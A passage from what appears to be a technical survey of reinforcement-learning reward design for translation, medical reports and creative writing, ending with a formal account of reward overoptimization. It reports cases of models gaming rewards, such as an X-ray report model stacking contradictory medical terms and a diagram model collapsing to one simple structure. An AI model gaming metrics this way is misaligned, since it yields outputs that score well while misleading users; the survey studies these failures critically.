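*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, reports separate scores after SFT and after reinforcement learning. The reward was an equal mixture of MetricX and ChrF++, a variant of ChrF, both applied to whole outputs. Reinforcement learning changed xCOMET, which is on a scale from 0 to 1, by between −0.001 and +0.012 across twelve sets of results. The largest gain was from 0.735 to 0.747, for translation into English. This shows that reinforcement learning can add very little after thorough SFT, though TranslateGemma may have gained more from it because its rewards were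 richer.

The closest evidence on whether the spans help is the comparison by Ramos and colleagues, in which professional translators saw no clear advantage for word-level over sentence-level training.

Changing the mix of rewards can also change a translation model's style. For the WMT competition, Finkelstein, Kovacs and colleagues (2025) likewise trained Gemma 3 with SFT and then reinforcement learning on translation metrics (*Google Translate's Research Submission to WMT2025*). They used different combinations of reward models to produce one system that aimed at fluent translations and another that was more literal.

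### A separate reward for each kind of fault

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) mixed levels before TranslateGemma, using a method called Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A small model answered factual questions with the help of supplied passages, and annotators marked faults in its answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a clause was irrelevant or a sentence was false, so Wu and colleagues worked with those units.

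They trained three reward models. One scores each clause for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, another scores each sentence for factual errors, and the last scores the whole answer for completeness. A clause or sentence earns +1 if it has no error and −1 if it has one. The method places each reward on the last token of the stretch it covers:

$$r_t = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T^k_j)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

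Here $R_k$ is reward model $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, $T^k_j$ is the position where its segment $j$ ends, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the KL penalty. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. An answer with two true sentences, containing three relevant clauses and one irrelevant one, would score 0.3 × (3 − 1) for relevance and 0.5 × 2 for facts. A completeness score of 0.2 would add 0.3 × 0.2, for a total of 1.66 before the KL penalty.

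TranslateGemma adds advantages together, whereas Fine-Grained RLHF adds rewards together and then uses PPO to compute advantages from the total. PPO carries each reward back to earlier tokens, so a false sentence also lowers the advantages of the words before it.

Wu and colleagues compared this with ordinary RLHF, whose reward model was trained on overall preferences between answers. People who judged 200 pairs of answers found the fine-grained model's answer more complete in 19.5% of pairs and less complete in 9.5%. Its answers contained fewer factual errors. Its lead in overall quality was narrower, with 30.5% wins, 24.5% losses and 45% ties, and could be chance (61 wins to 49). Annotators took roughly six minutes per question to give either kind of feedback.

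This comparison changed both the number of rewards and the amount of text each one covered. A second experiment, on avoiding toxic language, changed only the amount of text per reward. It used an existing toxicity detector to reward either the whole text or each sentence, with sentences rewarded for how much they lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. On a scale from 0 to 1, average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with whole-text scores and to 0.081 with sentence scores. Training on whole-text scores also made the text less fluent by an automatic measure, while training on sentence scores left it almost as fluent as before.

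Splitting up a score therefore helped here, although splitting BLEU in the same way had not helped translation. A likely reason is that a toxicity score rises sharply at the offending sentence, whereas a change in BLEU is weak evidence of whether the latest word was right. The same detector supplied both the reward and the toxicity figures, so some of the difference may reflect the detector's quirks.

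### Whole-text quality first, details later

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALARM*, used detailed rewards only for text that was already good overall. A general reward model gives each output a score $h$. Outputs below a threshold $\tau$ receive that score alone, and better outputs receive a bonus based on one aspect of quality, $a$. With equal weights, the rule is

$$R = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h < \tau \\ h + \sigma(a) & \text{if } h \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

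The function $\sigma$ turns the aspect score into a positive number, so passing the threshold always raises the reward. For long answers, the threshold $\tau$ was 0.6, and about 30% of the starting model's outputs scored above it. An answer that scored 0.5 would get a reward of 0.5. An answer that scored 0.7 and had an aspect score of 1 would get 0.7 + 0.73 = 1.43.

Lai and colleagues tried to avoid conflict by choosing the aspect reward that disagreed least often with the general score. For long answers they chose the factual reward from Fine-Grained RLHF, which scores each sentence, and for translation a grammar checker that marks individual words. However, an aspect reward that usually agrees with the general score adds little to it, and this rule may exclude rewards that measure something the general score misses.

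With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, ALARM's long answers won 54.0% of decided comparisons against those of a model trained on a plain weighted sum of the two rewards, and its translations won 52.0%. Both leads were smaller than the variation between training runs. ALARM's long answers won 49.2% of comparisons against those of a model trained on the factual reward alone. The selection rule had rejected the relevance reward, but a model trained with it did about as well, according to the same judge, as the one trained with the chosen reward.

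Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond N-grams*, used a schedule instead of a threshold. Their method, HiMed-RL, trains a model to write reports on chest X-rays and has rewards at three levels:

- At the token level, a BLEU-style score compares wording with a doctor's report.
- At the concept level, ROUGE-L and METEOR are combined with a bonus for medical keywords.
- At the level of meaning, an LLM judge grades accuracy, relevance and completeness.

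These levels describe what the metrics compare. The system still adds everything, along with a small reward for correct formatting, into one score per report, and GRPO gives every token the same advantage. The weight of the lower-level rewards at step $t$ is

$$\alpha_1(t) = \max\left(1 - \frac{t}{10{,}000},\; 0.1\right),$$

and the judge's weight is $1 - \alpha_1(t)$. Training thus starts entirely on wording, keywords and format. The judge counts for half the reward at step 5,000 and for 90% from step 9,000.

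Early in training, one report said both that the patient had "diffuse interstitial opacities" and that the "lungs are clear". Wang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking by piling up medical terms. The keyword bonus may have encouraged this, because it rewards listed terms whether or not they apply to the patient. The report on the same case became coherent after the judge's weight rose.

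The table shows results on one of the X-ray collections. RaTEScore measures whether a report has the right medical findings and was not part of the reward.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | RaTEScore |
|---|---|---|
| Token level only | 0.192 | not reported |
| Concept level only | 0.191 | not reported |
| Judge only | 0.101 | not reported |
| Token and concept levels | 0.258 | not reported |
| All levels, fixed equal weights | 0.264 | 0.525 |
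| All levels, shifting weights | 0.271 | 0.544 |

ROUGE-L is a poor test of the separate levels because it was part of the concept-level reward. The gain from shifting weights is also hard to interpret. The judge had half the weight throughout the fixed version but 90% by the end of the shifting version, so the larger final weight may have mattered more than the gradual change. A run with the judge's weight fixed at 90% would help to separate the two effects.

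On reports from an unfamiliar collection, HiMed-RL's model had a RaTEScore of 0.371. The 12.1% improvement claimed in the abstract matches the comparison with a medical model that scored 0.331. The improvement over Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that scored 0.348, is 6.6%. The journal abstract of *Beyond N-grams* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a different figure, 10.8%.

### When one score drowns out the others

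Rewards on different scales have unequal influence even when they are weighted equally. If a system adds a score from 0 to 100 to another from 0 to 1, a two-point difference on the first outweighs the entire range of the second, so the policy learns almost nothing from the second. TranslateGemma rescaled its rewards for this reason.

GRPO's normalisation does not solve the problem, because it usually works on the sum. The variance of a sum is

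$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}(r_k) + 2\sum_{j<k} \mathrm{Cov}(r_j, r_k),$$

where the covariance measures how far two rewards rise and fall together. As *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out, a reward on a large scale dominates this quantity, and GRPO divides every advantage by its square root. *CorrGRPO* replaces the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on scale. It leaves the sum of the rewards itself unchanged, however, so the larger reward can still decide which outputs rank highest in a group.

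*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and then normalises over the batch. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, explains that this also preserves information that adding the raw rewards can hide. The example below uses four invented translations with scores for accuracy and fluency. The last two columns show the advantages before normalisation over the batch.

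| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Sum | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0 | +1.07 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0 | −1.07 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | +1.41 | +1.37 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.41 | −1.37 |

If the software adds the scores first, A and B look identical and neither affects the policy. If it normalises first, it rewards A for accuracy and penalises B. Accuracy varies less than fluency in this group, so dividing each score by its standard deviation makes a point of accuracy count about four times as much as a point of fluency. This is sometimes useful, but it can also amplify noise in the metric, as GRPO's own division by the standard deviation can. Normalising first removes differences in scale, but it also makes the weights change from one prompt to the next.

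### Scores that conflict

Rescaling the scores cannot help when improving one lowers another. Wu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they changed only the weight of the relevance reward.

| Relevance weight | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences judged correct | Completeness score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
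| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

A heavier penalty for irrelevance made the answers shorter and less complete. They also became less accurate, probably because the model copied less from the supplied passages. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, average answer length on another set of questions rose from 102 to 179 tokens, and the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual reward, the model gave short, direct answers with many invented facts. The percentages in the table come from the reward models themselves, but a reading of 30 examples mostly confirmed the pattern.

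Choosing these weights partly means deciding what readers want, since some prefer a short answer and others a full one. The same is true of composite rewards for essays and stories.

Adding a reward can also make the result worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) tested rewards for translation between Tibetan and Chinese. All runs included a reward for writing in the right language. The translations scored 0.716 for similarity in meaning when the model was also rewarded for that similarity, 0.638 when it was rewarded for BLEU instead, and 0.618 when it was rewarded for both. A similarity test favours the model trained on similarity, but that does not explain why the combination scored below BLEU alone. The two rewards may have conflicted, or the combination may have needed different settings.

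### Do heavier weights work as intended?

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) is the widest test of weighting. It evaluated 48 configurations, which combined two language models, six reward functions, training with or without SFT beforehand, and two ways of generating the output. The models produced diagrams of business procedures in a structured format rather than prose. Automatic metrics scored each diagram for correct syntax, ease of understanding and agreement with a reference.

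Three of the reward functions gave one quality three times the weight of each of the others. The table shows the score for the emphasised quality, first with equal weights and then with the extra weight.

| Emphasised quality | Llama after SFT | Llama without SFT | Qwen after SFT | Qwen without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.664 → 0.769 | 0.888 → 0.881 | 0.875 → 0.898 |
| Ease of understanding | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.885 → 0.929 | 0.923 → 0.946 | 0.920 → 0.938 |
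| Agreement with reference | 0.594 → 0.564 | 0.546 → 0.588 | 0.567 → 0.548 | 0.601 → 0.594 |

Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default, mainly because of the results for models that had undergone SFT. For Llama after SFT, putting extra weight on a quality lowered the score for that quality in all three cases. They suggest that the four outputs in each group differed too little in the emphasised quality to provide a clear signal. Without SFT, however, extra weight went with a higher score in five of the six cases. The scores cover only valid diagrams, and some models produced few of them. Llama without SFT, trained with extra weight on syntax, produced 26 out of 105.

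Chance may explain many of these differences, because Rombach and colleagues trained each configuration only once. They also included two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward, computed by separate code. Llama after SFT scored 0.869 on syntax with one version and 0.926 with the other. Without SFT, it scored 0.839 and 0.664. The study's statistical tests account for variation between test items but not between training runs. Only the fall from 0.926 to 0.662 is clearly larger than the gaps between identical rewards.

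The study also suggests that a policy improves most on whichever quality is easiest to raise. Simpler diagrams score well on ease of understanding, and nearly all the trained models improved on it, however the scores were weighted. Invalid diagrams normally earned a reward of −1. When Rombach and colleagues changed this to 0 for Qwen after SFT, the model produced almost the same simple structure for every description. Its score for ease of understanding rose from 0.923 to 0.964, while its syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750.

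## Does the method improve essays and stories, which have no correct answer?

Human readers usually preferred the trained models' writing to writing from the original models or from models trained in other ways. However, these comparisons were small, and most of the published gains were measured by LLM judges, some of which were closely related to the reward used in training. The main systems use trained reward models, comparisons with a reference text, or detailed rubrics, and nearly all give a single reward to a text of several pages.

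### Why open-ended writing is harder to score

Two good translations of a sentence express the same content, but two excellent answers to "Write a ghost story set in a lighthouse" may share no characters, events or phrases. Counting the words a story shares with a reference story would therefore measure very little of its quality, and PrefBERT, which also depends on a reference, would have much the same problem.

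Some qualities also depend on how distant parts of a text fit together. A twist works because of what the reader learned earlier, and an essay's argument can fail even though every paragraph reads well. A scorer can mark a clumsy phrase as an error span, but when a plot stalls halfway, there is no single phrase to mark.

Readers also disagree about such writing. In *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026), two people rated the same texts without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement on overall quality was 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

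### Trained reward models combined with other checks

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. They skipped SFT and combined three rewards, for length, quality and format. For the length reward, another language model first estimates how many words the request calls for, as a range from $L_{\text{low}}$ to $L_{\text{up}}$. A text of $n$ words then earns

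$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} n/L_{\text{low}} & \text{if } n < L_{\text{low}} \\ 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{low}} \le n \le L_{\text{up}} \\ (L_{\max}-n)/(L_{\max}-L_{\text{up}}) & \text{if } n > L_{\text{up}} \end{cases}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the length at which the reward falls to zero. A request for 3,000 words gives a range of 2,700 to 3,300, so a draft of 1,350 words earns 0.5.

The quality reward comes from a version of Qwen2.5-72B trained on pairs of texts in which people had marked the better one. The format reward checks for a plan before the answer and penalises repetition, because a model can easily reach a length target by writing nearly the same paragraph again. The software normalises each reward within the group before averaging the rewards, as *GDPO* does.

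The table compares versions of the model. On the WritingBench benchmark, a small critic model gives scores from 1 to 10. Arena-Write turns wins and losses against six other models into an Elo rating, as in chess.

| Training | WritingBench | Arena-Write Elo |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on long texts written by other models | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning, no plan | 8.04 | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning with a plan | 8.12 | 1221 |
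| The same, after extra pretraining on books and reports | 8.69 | 1447 |

The three rewards beat SFT only when the model also wrote a plan. The Elo ratings also call for caution, because the judge for Arena-Write was Qwen2.5-72B, the same model Wu and colleagues had built the quality reward from. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also preferred LongWriter-Zero to six strong models, with win rates from 62% to 98% when ties count as half a win. Three human annotators also favoured LongWriter-Zero over two of those models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, though they declared more ties.

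LongWriter-Zero did less well at fiction. Its weakest area on WritingBench was literature and art, where it scored 8.4 and Qwen3-235B scored 8.7. It came last when Rajendhran and colleagues tested 14 models on requests for short stories, and they report that its writing was too long and very repetitive. Wu and colleagues had noticed related problems during training, including stock openings such as "Early morning" and slightly reworded repeats that the repetition penalty didn't catch.

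Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, dealt with a different conflict. A request for creative writing often includes strict conditions, such as a word limit or a required first sentence, and a quality score may ignore them. Their system uses a reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons, and a language model that checks whether a text meets every condition. If it breaks even one, the system subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from its quality score, large enough to put the text below the group's average:

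$$\delta \ge \frac{n\, r^{\text{vio}}_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the size of the group, $k$ is the number of texts that break a condition, $r^{\text{vio}}_{\max}$ is the highest quality score among those texts, and $\gamma$ is the minimum distance below the average. In the made-up group below, story A is over the word limit. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is (36 + 4 − 28)/3, or 4.

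| Story | Quality score | Score after penalty | Ordinary advantage | RLMR advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (too long) | 9 | 5 | +1.26 | −0.82 |
| B | 8 | 8 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| C | 6 | 6 | −0.63 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | −1.26 | −0.82 |

This penalty always makes A's advantage negative, whereas a fixed penalty might leave it positive. If every text in a group breaks a condition, the formula would divide by zero, so the system discards the group. It also discards groups whose scores are all very high or all very low.

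The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude models judged the outputs for the first two columns. WriteEval measures how often an output beats the answer that human experts chose from six strong models' answers. IFEval uses a program to check whether an output follows simple instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval wins | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.14 | 3.9% | 83.4% |
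| Quality only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 80.4% |
| Conditions only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Equal average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without discarding groups | 7.34 | 9.3% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 86.7% |

Training on quality alone made the model worse at following instructions, and training on conditions alone made it a worse writer. RLMR improved both, although much of its lead in writing quality over the simple average depended on discarding uninformative groups.

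Human evaluators also compared 200 outputs. They preferred RLMR to the quality-only model in 45.5% of comparisons and to the equal average in 33.5%. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. That calculation is valid only if every remaining comparison was a tie.

A reward can also target one narrow quality. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained models with eight billion parameters to imitate Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Thomas Hardy and Mark Twain. They first trained a small network to estimate whether the same author had written two passages. To teach it degrees of similarity, they had a language model rewrite between 10% and 90% of the sentences in passages from 978 books. The network's estimate made up 60% of the reward, a language model's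 score for story quality 30%, and a check on length and a proper ending 10%.

On a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to an author's style, the models trained with GRPO scored 0.98 for Austen, 0.96 for Twain, 0.82 for Hardy and 0.81 for Dickens. The best model without this training, GPT-oss-120B, scored between 0.37 and 0.66. The network that gave these scores also supplied the style reward during training, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly respond to vocabulary and subject matter. No human readers checked the scores, so the results do not show whether readers would also find the styles similar. The trained models had also undergone SFT on imitations of the same books, so the comparison does not show how much reinforcement learning added.

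### Comparisons, rubrics and human stories

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the quality score with a comparison. An LLM judge, Qwen-Plus, compares the policy's text with a reference written by a language model. The policy receives a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Because LLM judges tend to favour the text presented first, the system always puts the policy's text second, which makes it harder to win.

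This reward is harder to earn when the reference is better. A model with seven billion parameters improved from 83.7 to 87.0 on WritingBench when it was trained with references from Qwen-Plus. Training it with the best available reference for every prompt lowered its score to 82.5, probably because it lost too often at the start to learn what a better text looks like. Lei and colleagues therefore increased the difficulty gradually, which is called a curriculum. Each prompt has a list of references from weak to strong, and the model moves on to the next one when it beats the current one. They also chose prompts on which other models did much better than the model being trained, so that it had room to improve.

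Across three writing benchmarks, the full method raised the seven-billion-parameter model's average from 82.2 to 84.5. Without the curriculum, the average was 83.4. Additional SFT on the reference texts gave an average of 82.0. Because the models had already had extensive SFT on writing, these results support the claim that reinforcement learning can still help when more SFT does not. Using GRPO instead of the method's usual PPO gave the same average.

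These tests used different language models as judges than training did. The WritingBench benchmark was still not fully independent, because its developers had also produced many of the training prompts and the model that ranked the references. Human annotators compared outputs for 100 instructions and preferred the trained models to their best SFT competitors more often than not.

POLARIS uses a rubric designed for stories. Gemini 3 Flash awards each draft up to 100 points for six strengths, such as the narrative arc, the depth of the characters and the voice. It then deducts points for ten kinds of fault, including clichés, inconsistent details and too much explanation. A draft that earns 70 points for strengths and loses 25 for faults would score 45, which the software divides by 108, the highest possible total. Rajendhran and colleagues found that short drafts scored too well because they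 had fewer sentences that could lose points. So they scale the reward by the square root of the draft's length divided by the requested length, and a draft a quarter as long as requested keeps half its reward.

The other main idea is to add a human story to each group. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, writes five stories, and the software adds the published story from which the prompt was derived. The five drafts get ordinary GRPO advantages, while the human story gets

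$$A^* = \alpha\, \frac{r^* - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r^*$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five drafts' rewards, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the drafts score 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 and the human story 0.70, the best draft has an advantage of 1.41 and the human story 1.13. If the drafts' scores were half as far apart, the best draft would still have 1.41, but the human story would have 2.26. The human example thus gains influence as the policy's own stories become harder to tell apart.

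This method is partly SFT, because it makes the words of a human text more likely. But ordinary SFT on the same 1,388 stories gave very poor results. GPT-5.4 judged every result in the table. The training stories were at most 4,000 words long.

| Text | Story rubric, all lengths | Story rubric, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 |
| After SFT | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 |
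| After GRPO with the rubric | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 |
| After GRPO with the rubric and human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 |
| Human stories | 68.7 | 71.4 | 74.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the rubric reward, and the human stories helped mainly with long requests. Chance could explain some of the difference between the two GRPO versions, since Rajendhran and colleagues trained each model only once. The evaluation used a different judge from training but the same story rubric, so EQ-Bench Longform, which uses a separate though related rubric, is better evidence that the writing improved.

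In the blind test, two human annotators rated 60 texts one at a time, and Rajendhran and colleagues calculated win rates from those ratings, counting a tie as half a win. POLARIS won 67.5% of its comparisons with the model it started from, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Against Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times as large, it won 51.2%, effectively a draw. The annotators praised POLARIS's voice and atmosphere but complained of heavy, jargon-filled language and details that contradicted each other. The training run cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge.

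### Which kind of score is the better teacher?

Lei and colleagues compared training on pointwise scores, where the judge rates one text at a time, with training on pairwise comparisons. The model scored 83.7 on WritingBench before training, 84.5 after pointwise training, and 87.0 after pairwise training. But only the pairwise judge had a good reference text, so the larger gain may have come from the reference as much as from the comparison.

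With pairwise rewards in GRPO, a text can earn only three values, and if every text in the group loses to the reference, all the advantages are zero. Comparing the group's texts with one another would avoid this, but a group of eight would need 28 comparisons. *Right in the Right Way (2026)* also uses pairwise judgements to train a story writer, and it instructs the judge not to prefer a story merely for being shorter.

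A rubric allows many more values, so ties should be rarer, and it needs no reference text. A developer can also see from its scores which qualities have improved. Rajendhran and colleagues give this as one reason for avoiding trained reward models, which reduce a story's quality to a single number. The separate scores help the developer more than the policy, because POLARIS adds them up before GRPO uses them. A story with a dull plot and a fine style can still get the same reward as one with a fine plot and a dull style.

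Their more serious objection is that a trained reward model can become less accurate as the policy's writing moves away from the reward model's training examples. A general LLM judge was trained on far more varied text, so it may score new kinds of writing more accurately. But it is also fixed during training, and a policy can learn what it scores highly too. The POLARIS experiments did not test this argument because they did not include a version with a trained reward model.

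The case for trained reward models is that they can learn what readers of fiction like. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,133 prompts, each with four stories, in which the scorer has to pick the preferred story. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Scorer | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| QRM, a general reward model | 14.9 |
| ArmoRM, the best general reward model tested | 49.7 |
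| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 66.3 |
| StoryReward, trained on story preferences | 75.0 |

StoryReward has only eight billion parameters. Its training data included about 100,000 pairs of stories, with preferences based on reader numbers on literary websites, choices by language models, and the assumption that a human original is better than a machine's rewrite of it. Xia and colleagues checked that assumption on only 20 examples, so the model may have learned partly to recognise machine writing rather than good stories. The test's correct answers also came partly from language models, since four of them usually voted first and people then verified the result.

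In a more practical test, human annotators ranked 16 machine-written stories for each of about 100 prompts, and several scorers were each used to select the best one. StoryReward's choice ranked below a rival scorer's in fewer than 30% of cases. Xia and colleagues did not use it for reinforcement learning, which is a harder test of a scorer than choosing among 16 stories. The results support training a specialised scorer for fiction, but they do not show whether it would become outdated. The LLM judges in the test are also older than the ones developers would use now.

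### Feedback on paragraphs

LongWriter-Zero, Writing-RL, RLMR, the authorial-style models and POLARIS all assign the reward to the text as a whole. The POLARIS judge quotes evidence for its scores, but GRPO still applies the same advantage to every word of the draft.

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SH-PRM, a method that rewards individual paragraphs of research reports. It starts with an outline. The model being trained writes eight versions of the next paragraph, all continuing the same earlier text. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each version from 0 to 5 on adherence to the outline, coherence with the earlier text, and relevance to the question. GRPO then compares the eight versions' average scores.

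To see why this might help, suppose that a report's total reward is the sum of its paragraphs' rewards. With a single reward for the report, the update for paragraph $t$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\Big(r_t + \sum_{k \neq t} r_k\Big),$$

where $y_t$ is now a whole paragraph and $r_t$ is its reward. SH-PRM keeps only $r_t$, so a weak paragraph no longer benefits from strong ones around it.

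The table shows overall scores on DeepResearch Bench, a test of long research reports.

| Model | Before training | One reward per report | One reward per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.5 | 33.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.9 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 |

Xu and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from judging paragraphs separately and how much from rewarding them separately. When they scored each paragraph of Qwen3-8B's reports but gave every paragraph the total as its reward, the model scored 34.2. About a third of the gain over a single report score therefore came from the more detailed judging, and the rest from giving each paragraph its own reward. The rubric also affected the results. Qwen3-32B scored 38.8 with three separate scores per paragraph and 36.5 with one overall score.

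Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the training judge and the evaluator, although a Qwen judge ranked the methods in the same order. Human annotators also ranked the three versions of each report, with 1 as the best. The average rank was 1.84 for paragraph rewards, 2.41 for report rewards and 2.72 for the untrained model. These figures favour SH-PRM, but they add up to 6.97, while ranks of 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6. Either the annotators handled ties in an unusual way or one of the numbers is wrong.

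Xu and colleagues describe the other paragraphs' rewards as interference. This is correct for earlier paragraphs, which a later one cannot affect, but less convincing for the paragraphs that follow. If the opening of a detective story mentions an unlocked window, the benefit may come ten pages later, and a reward for the opening alone would not reflect it. *DeepSeekMath* kept this information by adding the scores of later steps to each step's own score. Leaving it out may matter little for a research report with a fixed outline, but it could be a serious problem for a plot.

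Using smaller segments helped only up to a point. Qwen3-8B scored 34.3 with two segments per report, 37.0 with six and 33.6 with ten. The best segment size probably depends on how much of a text a judge needs to read to evaluate a passage.

Other researchers divide the task differently. *RELATE (2026)*, a system for advertising copy, adds token-level advantages to those for the complete text, as TranslateGemma does. *OUTLINEFORGE (2026)* uses a hierarchy to let the model plan scientific writing at more than one scale. For fiction, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained models to reason about the next chapter of a human-written book, which makes the chapter the unit of training.

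### Comparisons with human writers

The human readers in the tests of LongWriter-Zero, Writing-RL, RLMR and POLARIS judged only text written by models. Rajendhran and colleagues compared models with published stories, but used LLM judges. In Gemini 3 Flash's pairwise comparisons on 45 prompts, the human stories had an Elo rating of 1464 and POLARIS had 1419, which on the usual Elo scale means the human story would win about 56% of the time. The gap was much wider when GPT-5.4 scored a larger set of prompts with the story rubric, with 68.7 for the human stories and 52.1 for POLARIS.

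One likely reason for the difference is that Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge used to train POLARIS. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked its own stories below those of POLARIS, which is evidence against a bias toward its own writing. This does not rule out a bias toward POLARIS's stories, since POLARIS was trained to get high scores from Gemini.

GPT-5.4 may also have a conflict of interest, because it scored its own stories. It gave them 72.4, above the human average, although for requests of 8,000 to 12,000 words it rated the human stories higher, at 71.4 against 59.5. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models and LLM judges were much less accurate when the preferred story was by a person and the alternatives were by models, so such judges may underrate human writers. In a 2024 study that Xia and colleagues cite, Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts apply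 tests of creativity to stories. Those by language models were three to ten times less likely to pass than those by professional authors. The models in that study are much older than POLARIS, so it doesn't show how large the gap is now.

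## Why can the score rise while the writing gets worse?

A text can get a high score because it is good or because the metric overrates it, and training makes both kinds of text more likely. The harm depends on how strongly training optimizes the score, how large the metric's worst errors are, and where they occur. If the errors are moderate and spread evenly across texts, the writing keeps improving, though by less than the score suggests. If some errors are huge, or if errors are concentrated in strange kinds of text, the score can keep rising after the writing starts getting worse.

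### How selection picks up errors

Goodhart's law started as a remark about British monetary policy in the 1970s. It can be made exact by writing a text's score $U$ as its true quality $V$ plus the metric's error $X$:

$$U = V + X.$$

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent across the texts a policy might write for a prompt, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 texts scores about 3.5. Quality and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of that on average, about 1.8 points. A judge who could see true quality would pick a text with an average quality of 2.5.

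Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. With both means at 0, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

If the variance of the scoring errors is four times the variance of quality, then on average only a fifth of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean comes from quality. But texts with higher scores are still better on average, so a developer who raises the score cutoff still gets somewhat better texts.

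This is no longer true if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. The table shows averages for the best-scoring text with normal errors and with heavy-tailed errors. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that its variance is also 1.

| Texts to choose from | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Score, heavy-tailed errors | Quality, heavy-tailed errors |
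|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 17 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.1 |

With heavy-tailed errors, selecting the highest-scoring text from 10,000 instead of 100 quadruples the score but lowers the quality by more than three quarters. Quality alone almost never brings a text's score to 17, but an error of 17 occurs about once in 23,000 texts, so the selected text is usually an ordinary one with an unusually large error. The two metrics would look similar in a validation study of a few hundred texts, because their errors have the same variance and extreme errors are rare.

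### How far can training go before quality falls?

Gao and colleagues wanted to track true quality throughout training, but that would have taken far too many human ratings. They replaced the human raters with a reward model with six billion parameters and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels as proxies. Then they optimised against a proxy, either by picking the best of $n$ answers or by training a policy with PPO, and measured the gold reward as they did so.

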